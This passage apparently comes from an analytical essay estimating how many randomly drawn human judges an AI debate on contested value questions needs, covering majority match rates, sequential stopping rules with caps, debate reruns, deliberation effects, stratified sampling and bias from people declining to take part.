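The ranges cover different ways of scoring the models. One of the eight scores never gave a significant result for DICES. For the toxicity comments, tracking raters required two to five times as many ratings in total on most scores. All these figures assume that 30% of the worse model's responses were scrambled. A smaller difference between the models would take more ratings to detect. In an earlier experiment on five datasets, which Pandita and colleagues summarise, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total were enough to capture the full range of opinion, provided each item had more than ten.

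Research on machine translation supports the opposite advice. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rankings of translation systems were consistently more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many documents. The researchers had only three ratings per document, so they could not test larger numbers, but arithmetic supports their finding. If a study can collect B ratings and uses K independent raters for each item, the variance of its overall average is (K × variance between items + variance between raters)/B. This is smallest when K is 1, because each new item also brings in a new rater and so reduces both sources of variation.

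That argument applies to an average over many items. When a panel decides a single value question, extra debates on other subjects will not make its verdict more reliable, so a developer who wants dependable verdicts on particular questions needs many judges for each. A developer who uses the verdicts only to train a model may do better with one judge per debate, because the model can learn from the pattern across thousands of debates. Homan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Christopher Lin and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about training data in general. But a model trained this way would learn how people tend to vote, and its verdict on any one contested question would be a prediction that nobody had checked against a panel.

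## How many randomly drawn judges would an AI debate on contested values need?

If the public would split 60–40 after hearing a debate, a panel of about 65 judges deciding by simple majority would reach the public's verdict 95% of the time. The same reliability takes about 270 judges for a 55–45 split and about 1,700 for a 52–48 split. These figures assume that a developer draws the judges at random from everyone eligible, that everyone drawn takes part, that all of them read the same debate, and that each votes alone. Real debates will depart from each of these assumptions, but nobody has measured how often panels agree on a value debate, so any number has to be calculated.

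### One vote each

A panel misses the population verdict when its vote share falls short of the majority's true share by more than the majority's margin over one half. By chance, a panel's share falls more than 1.645 standard errors short about 5% of the time. A 95% match rate therefore requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors. The standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and solving for the number of judges gives:

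n = z²p(1−p)/(p−½)², with z = 1.645

At 55–45, p(1−p) is 0.2475 and the squared margin is 0.0025, so n is 2.706 × 0.2475/0.0025, or 268.

Two panels that each have a 95% match rate return the same verdict about 90% of the time. For them to agree 95% of the time, each needs a match rate of 97.4%, which raises z to 1.949 and takes 40% more judges.

| Public's split | Judges for a 95% match rate | Judges for 95% repeat agreement | Judges for a 99% match rate |
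|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 15 | 21 | 29 |
| 60–40 | 65 | 91 | 130 |
| 55–45 | 270 | 380 | 540 |
| 52–48 | 1,700 | 2,400 | 3,400 |
| 51–49 | 6,800 | 9,500 | 13,500 |

A developer does not know in advance how the population will split, and the split varies between questions. Suppose the majority's share is equally likely to lie anywhere from 50% to 70%. Averaged over such questions, panels of 25 match the population's verdict about 80% of the time, panels of 100 about 90% and panels of 400 about 95%. Two panels of 400 agree with each other on about 93% of questions. Quadrupling the panel only halves the error rate, because most errors come from questions near 50–50.

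Debate researchers use far smaller panels. Carro and colleagues deliberately kept their groups small because people can supervise AI at scale only if each judgement takes little time. A majority of three independent judges matches the population verdict 65% of the time when the population splits 60–40, and 57% of the time when it splits 55–45. If 270 judges spend a quarter of an hour each, one question takes about 68 hours of human time. That is too much for every debate in a training run, but feasible for a few important questions.

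Bhattacharyya and Dey (2015), in *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, studied how many randomly chosen votes are needed to name an election's winner with an error probability of at most δ. When each voter names one candidate, the number is proportional to (1/ε²) log(1/δ), where ε is the share of votes that would have to change to reverse the result. At 55–45, ε is 5%. Every method needs at least a number of that order, so a cleverer way of counting judges' votes could reduce the number of judges by at most a constant factor.

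If each judge names only one answer, the required number of judges doesn't depend on the size of the electorate or the number of answers, so a debate between five answers needs roughly as many judges as a debate between two with the same ε. If judges instead ranked all the answers and each rank earned points, the number would grow with the logarithm of the number of answers. These results describe how the requirement grows, but such proofs overestimate the number of judges needed. For a 55–45 split, a standard inequality of the kind Bhattacharyya and Dey use guarantees a 95% match rate only with about 600 judges or more, which is more than twice the number actually needed.

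### Near-even splits

Bhattacharyya and Dey assume a margin of at least ε, and point out that if a single vote could change the winner, finding the winner requires counting every vote. At exactly 50–50, the population has no majority verdict for a panel to match, and two panels of any size contradict each other half the time. At 51–49 a majority exists, but finding it takes about 6,800 judges, and a slightly different wording of the question could reverse it.

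A panel's vote share remains useful even when its verdict does not. Two panels of 400 drawn from an evenly divided public might vote 52% to 48% for A and 51% to 49% for B. Their verdicts conflict, but both vote shares show a closely divided public, since chance typically moves each share by only 2.5 percentage points. A developer should therefore publish the vote share along with any verdict.

When a use requires a verdict, a developer can set a margin in advance and return "no clear majority" for any closer vote. For example, a side might need at least 55% of the votes from 400 independent judges to win.

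| Public's split | Panel chooses A | No clear majority | Panel chooses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 2.6% | 94.9% | 2.6% |
| 52–48 for A | 12.5% | 87.2% | 0.3% |
| 55–45 for A | 52% | 48% | under 0.1% |
| 60–40 for A | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The margin moves the hard cases from 50% public support to 55%, where half of panels find a clear majority and two panels still return the same result only half the time. But the disagreement is much less serious. With an evenly divided public, the chance that one panel chooses A and another chooses B falls from about 50% to about 0.1%. A system could reasonably present both positions if one panel returned "A" and the next "no clear majority", but it would have no basis for doing anything if they returned "A" and "B". The developer has to set the margin before seeing any votes, because otherwise anyone who disliked a result could call it too close.

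Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, use a similar third outcome when sampling answers from an AI model. Their procedure asks a model the same question repeatedly, stops early if one answer is clearly the most common, and gives no answer if the budget is too small to establish which one is. On a set of school mathematics problems, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight per question and gave no answer to 18.8% of the questions. The version with proven error limits needed more than their budget of sixteen samples, so they used one calibrated by experiment.

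Liu and colleagues say that a refusal reflects the procedure and its budget and does not prove that the question is unanswerable. Similarly, "no clear majority" from 400 judges means only that 400 judges did not establish one. Liu and colleagues also warn that the procedure finds the most common answer, which may be wrong. That is a weakness in mathematics, but on a contested value question the panel is meant to find the most common answer.

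### How much a wrong verdict costs

The match rate counts a miss at 51–49 the same as a miss at 70–30. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) instead measures how much worse off the population is when a panel decides for it. It represents people and options as points in a space, where the distance between a person and an option is how much that person would dislike it. The panel picks the option with the smallest total distance from its own members. The paper then compares the whole population's total distance from that option with the smallest total possible.

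There is a proof that if the panel's size is proportional to ε⁻² ln(m/ε), where m is the number of options, the population's total (where lower is better) will on average be at most 1+ε times the best possible. The panel size this requires does not depend on the size of the population and grows only logarithmically with the number of options, so going from two options to two hundred adds relatively few people.

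A simple case shows how this measure differs from the match rate. Suppose everyone is at distance 0 from the option they prefer and 1 from the other. With a 60–40 split, choosing the minority's option makes the total distance 1.5 times the minimum. With a 51–49 split, it makes the total only 1.04 times the minimum. A single random judge would miss the population verdict 49% of the time in the 51–49 case, but would raise the expected total by only 2%. By this measure, near-even splits need few judges because either verdict is nearly as good.

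This view is reasonable for a question such as where to build a library. It is less convincing when a verdict declares one side's values the right ones for an AI system to act on, since people may object to an arbitrary choice even when the public is evenly divided. The theorem also assumes that the panel chooses the option with the smallest total distance. A simple majority can choose a different option, because single votes don't show how strongly each judge feels.

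The theorem's constants are large, so for two options and ε = 0.1, the proof uses a panel of nearly 10,000. In simulations with survey data, much smaller panels did well, and the average total approached the best possible as panels grew to 40 people. But a single panel can do much worse than the average. If only 10 people in a population of 1,000 prefer one option, a random draw of 10 will almost never pick exactly those people, but if it does, the panel chooses an option whose total is 99 times the best.

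Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues (2025) extended this work to other kinds of decision in *The Panel Complexity of Sortition*. (Sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot.) When a panel divides a budget among projects, the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of projects. A debate about how to divide money among ten programmes could therefore need around ten times as many judges as a debate about one. When a panel chooses a location, reducing the chance of a badly wrong choice tenfold takes only a fixed number of extra people. Like Caragiannis and colleagues, they assume that everyone is equally likely to be on the panel and that nobody refuses.

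### Adding judges until one side is ahead

A panel large enough for a close question is wastefully large for a clear one. A developer can avoid some of the waste by adding judges until one side leads by a set number of votes. If the required lead is k, the match rate M and the average number of judges N are:

M = 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)ᵏ) and N = k(2M−1)/(2p−1)

These are the standard results for two gamblers who each start with k coins and bet one coin at a time until one gambler has none left. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used them to design a system in which AI models vote on each step of a long puzzle. A lead of three votes was enough at each step, and the system completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Their models were almost always right on a single step, so most votes ended quickly. Votes on contested values will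 be much closer, so they will need a larger lead.

For a 95% match rate at 55–45, ((1−p)/p)ᵏ must be at most 0.05/0.95, so the lead k must be at least 15. The table shows how a lead of 15 performs, again assuming independent judges who all read the same debate.

| Public's split | Match rate with a lead of 15 | Average number of judges | Fixed panel with a 95% match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | over 99.9% | 38 | 15 |
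| 60–40 | 99.8% | 75 | 65 |
| 55–45 | 95% | 136 | 270 |
| 52–48 | 77% | 201 | 1,700 |
| 50–50 | no majority to match | 225 | none |

At 55–45, the rule halves the number of judges on average. At 60–40 it uses slightly more than the smallest adequate panel, but a developer who didn't know the split and wanted to be safe at 55–45 would have needed a fixed panel of 270. The closest questions still require many judges. Reaching 95% at 52–48 takes a lead of 37 and an average of about 830 judges, half the fixed number.

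Recruiting judges one at a time is slow, so a developer would probably add them in batches. If they check the count only after every 20 votes, the lead will often have passed 15 by the time they check. With a 55–45 split, the average panel grows to about 170 judges and the match rate rises to about 97%.

Crowdsourcing researchers have developed similar rules for deciding when to stop collecting labels from paid workers for an image or search result. *Optimal Stopping and Worker Selection in Crowdsourcing* (2017) extends the statistician Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test to also choose which worker to ask next. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2014) takes account of each worker's quality score. Both methods rely on some workers being better at finding the right label, which has no equivalent on a contested value question.

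### Why the rule needs a cap

When the pool of judges is evenly split, reaching a lead of 15 votes takes 225 judges on average. About one in twelve such debates would need more than 500 judges and one in 200 more than 1,000, and each side would still be equally likely to win. Without a cap, the least meaningful verdicts would tend to require the most judges.

*Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (Bhatt, Gehrlein and Valkanova, 2026) describes the same budgeting problem in election audits, where officials check a result by sampling ballots. Local election boards in Maryland found such audits hard to staff, because a close contest could take days of work and threaten the certification deadline. The paper derives the best stopping rule when votes arrive over time and a decision is due by a fixed date. The lead required to stop rises as more people vote, until too few voters remain to overturn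 it, and falls to zero at the deadline.

They tested an approximate version of the rule on past referendums of Polkadot, a blockchain network whose members vote on its spending. With an error tolerance of 2%, the rule would have settled the median referendum on day 11 of 28, with about 60% of the eventual votes in, and its decision differed from the outcome at the deadline in fewer than 2% of cases. The required lead falls to zero as the budget runs out because their decision-maker must choose a side. A developer who can return "no clear majority" has no reason to reduce the required lead in this way.

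But a cap alone detects ties poorly. With a lead of 15 and a cap of 400 judges, about 86% of exact ties would still produce a "winner", because a running count has many chances to drift 15 votes from even. Reducing that to 5% requires a lead of 45. On a clearer question, where opinion splits 60–40, a panel would then find the majority about 98% of the time but need about 225 judges on average, three times as many as with a lead of 15. That is still well under the 400 that a fixed panel with the 55% margin would use for nearly the same result.

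Stopping early can also bias the verdict, because a panel that stops early consists mostly of people who respond quickly. Bhatt and colleagues assume that when people vote is unrelated to how they vote, but people who answer an invitation within an hour may differ from those who take a week. A developer can reduce this bias by waiting for everyone in a batch to vote before checking the lead.

### Running the debate more than once

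The calculations so far treat the debate as fixed. But AI models generate text partly at random, so two debates between the same models on the same question will contain different arguments, and the support share will change from one debate to the next.

Suppose rerunning the debate moves the support share by 8 points (as a standard deviation). The error in a panel's vote share then has two independent parts, whose variances add up:

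error² = (8² ÷ number of debates) + (50² ÷ total number of judges)

The second part uses 50 points because a single vote has that standard deviation when the public is evenly divided. The population verdict now means the majority's view averaged over all the debates the models might have produced. The table gives the typical error for an even split and the match rate for an average split of 60–40.

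| Design | Total judges | Typical error | Match rate at 60–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One debate, 100 judges | 100 | 9.4 points | 86% |
| One debate, 1,000 judges | 1,000 | 8.2 points | 89% |
| Ten debates, 10 judges each | 100 | 5.6 points | 96% |
| 100 debates, one judge each | 100 | 5.1 points | 98% |

Using ten times as many judges for one debate barely improves the result, and no number of judges could raise the match rate above 89%. Spreading 100 judges over ten debates does much better. Giving each judge a separate debate works best, and it brings the number of judges needed for a 60–40 split back to about 65. Since generating another debate costs little compared with paying a judge, a developer has little reason to show one debate to a whole panel unless the judges will discuss it or the aim is to measure how people differ.

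The figure of 8 points is an assumption, as no published experiment measures it for value debates. The nearest evidence is weak and comes from a factual task. *MADIAVE* (2025) reports how accuracy varied between runs when AI models debated which attributes a description implies but leaves unstated. For one of the weaker models, the standard deviation was 2.7 points before the debate and 3.9 after one round, while stronger models varied less. Each run's accuracy is an average over many items, which partly cancels differences on single items, so a single debate could vary much more.

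A developer could measure how much a debate's persuasiveness varies between runs by running it many times, each before a separate panel. With 30 judges per panel and an evenly divided public, the share of judges favoring a given side would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points even if every run were equally persuasive. If the observed standard deviation were 12 points, differences between the runs would account for √(12² − 9.1²), or about 8 points. Ten runs would be too few to distinguish 12 from 9.1 with any confidence. Fifty would be enough and would require 1,500 judges.

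Rerunning a debate does not remove biases that every run shares, such as models arguing more skilfully for one side or a question worded in its favour. A developer can design the debates to cancel some of these biases. Carro and colleagues, for example, had their debaters write simultaneously and produced each debate in two versions with the order of the arguments swapped, so neither side always came first.

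### What conferring costs

If judges discuss the debate before they vote, their votes are no longer independent. The usual measure of this is the correlation ρ between the votes of two people in the same group, which is 0 if they are no more alike than two strangers' and 1 if the group always votes as one. For n judges in groups of m, the effective panel size is:

n/(1 + (m−1)ρ)

If 96 judges deliberate in groups of 12 and the correlation between votes within a group is 0.2, they count as 96 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 30 independent judges. When the population is split 60–40, the chance that the judges' majority matches the population's falls from 98% to 87%. The developer would need about 208 judges to raise it to 95%. Smaller groups lose less, since the same 96 people count as 60 independent judges in groups of four and 80 in pairs. The correlation of 0.2 is only illustrative, because nobody has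 published a figure for people who discuss AI debates.

The same formula describes judges who share a debate. In the rerun example, the thousand judges of a single debate count as about 38.

The formula assumes that discussion makes group members more alike without changing the average support share. Real discussion usually strengthens the initial majority, which can make the loss in reliability much smaller. Suppose the public is split 60–40 in favor of A, and 99 judges are divided into nine groups of eleven that all end up unanimous. If each group adopts its initial majority's view, it chooses A 75% of the time, and a majority of the nine groups chooses A about 95% of the time, close to the 98% for 99 judges voting alone. If each group's chance of choosing A instead equals its initial share of support for A, a majority of the groups chooses A 73% of the time. The loss from conferring therefore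 depends more on whether groups follow their initial majorities than on how unanimous they become.

Discussion can pull AI judges strongly towards agreement. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Human judges may conform more or less than these AI judges did.

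Votes are also correlated across debates when the same people judge many of them. Errors then cluster, though no single verdict becomes less reliable. If a panel of 100 happens to include too many people who put individual liberty first, it will lean the same way on every question where liberty is at stake. Drawing a new panel for each question avoids this.

### Choosing a more balanced panel

A developer can divide the public into groups and draw a fixed number of judges from each. This method, called stratified sampling, prevents a panel from having too many people from one group by chance.

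Suppose half the public leans towards A before the debate and half doesn't. Afterwards, 80% of the first half and 40% of the second vote for A, so the overall split is 60–40. Under simple random drawing, the variance of a single vote is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Drawing equal numbers of judges from each half leaves only the variation within the halves, which averages (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20. This reduction of one sixth lowers the number of judges needed for a 95% match rate from 65 to 54. If the halves had voted 65% and 55% for A, the reduction would have been about 1%.

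The saving depends on dividing people by something closely related to their vote. Organisers of citizens' assemblies usually balance them by age, gender, region and similar characteristics. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also balances opinion. They used each of several methods to draw 250 panels of 40 from 1,151 British survey respondents, then compared each panel's concern about climate change with that of all the respondents.

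| How they drew the panels | Average error in climate concern | Seats out of 40 in the wrong category |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0939 | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic characteristics | 0.0945 | 3.8 |
| The same quotas plus political party | 0.0910 | 3.6 |
| The same quotas plus party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 1.4 |

The demographic quotas did not help at all, and a party quota barely did, although party and climate concern were moderately related. Only a quota on climate concern itself made a substantial difference. For an AI debate, this suggests asking people about the disputed question before choosing the panel. How much smaller the panel could be depends on how well their answers predict their votes after the debate, which is still unclear.

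Caragiannis and colleagues tested a more elaborate method, which spreads the panel across people with different characteristics while giving everyone the same chance of a place. If the panel has at least three members, no panel the method can draw makes the population's total more than 127 times the best possible. That guarantee is weak, but simple random drawing has no fixed limit. The method also did better on average in the simulations.

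### When people decline

Most people an organiser invites may decline. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) points out that the usual argument for drawing lots assumes a panel taken directly from the population, whereas real organisers invite a large random sample and then choose from those who volunteer. The volunteers may not resemble the public, so organisers set quotas, such as one for members with a college degree.

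Larger panels do not correct an imbalance among the volunteers. If 5% of the half of the public that leans towards A accept the invitation, compared with 10% of the other half, only a third of the volunteers come from the first half. The volunteers then split 53–47 for A instead of 60–40, and a panel drawn from them needs about 600 judges for a 95% match rate, nine times as many as before. Quotas for the two halves would restore the 60–40 split if, within each half, the people who accept would vote like those who decline.

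That condition fails if people's reasons for declining are connected to how they would vote. In a debate about immigration, people with strong views on one side may be more willing to take part than everyone else, whatever their age or education. Suppose 5% of the people who would end up voting for A accept, and 10% of those who would vote for B. The volunteers would then favour B by 57% to 43%, although the public favours A. A panel of 65 would reach the population verdict only 12% of the time, and a panel of 270 only 1% of the time. Adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely, and two panels of 270 would nearly always agree with each other.

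If the public favors A over B by 60–40, most volunteers will favor B once A's supporters accept less than two thirds as often as B's. Nobody has measured acceptance rates for AI debates, so we can't say how likely this is. Paying people more and asking for less of their time would probably narrow such differences, which is another reason for short debates and separate votes.

Some people also drop out after accepting. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) describes citizens' assemblies that lose members around the first day, leaving the panel too small or unbalanced, and proposes choosing the panel with likely dropouts in mind. Online judges are easier to replace, but replacements don't help if the people who quit halfway through a debate are those who found one side's arguments offensive. A developer can check for this by recording each judge's opinion at the start and comparing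 those who finished with those who left.
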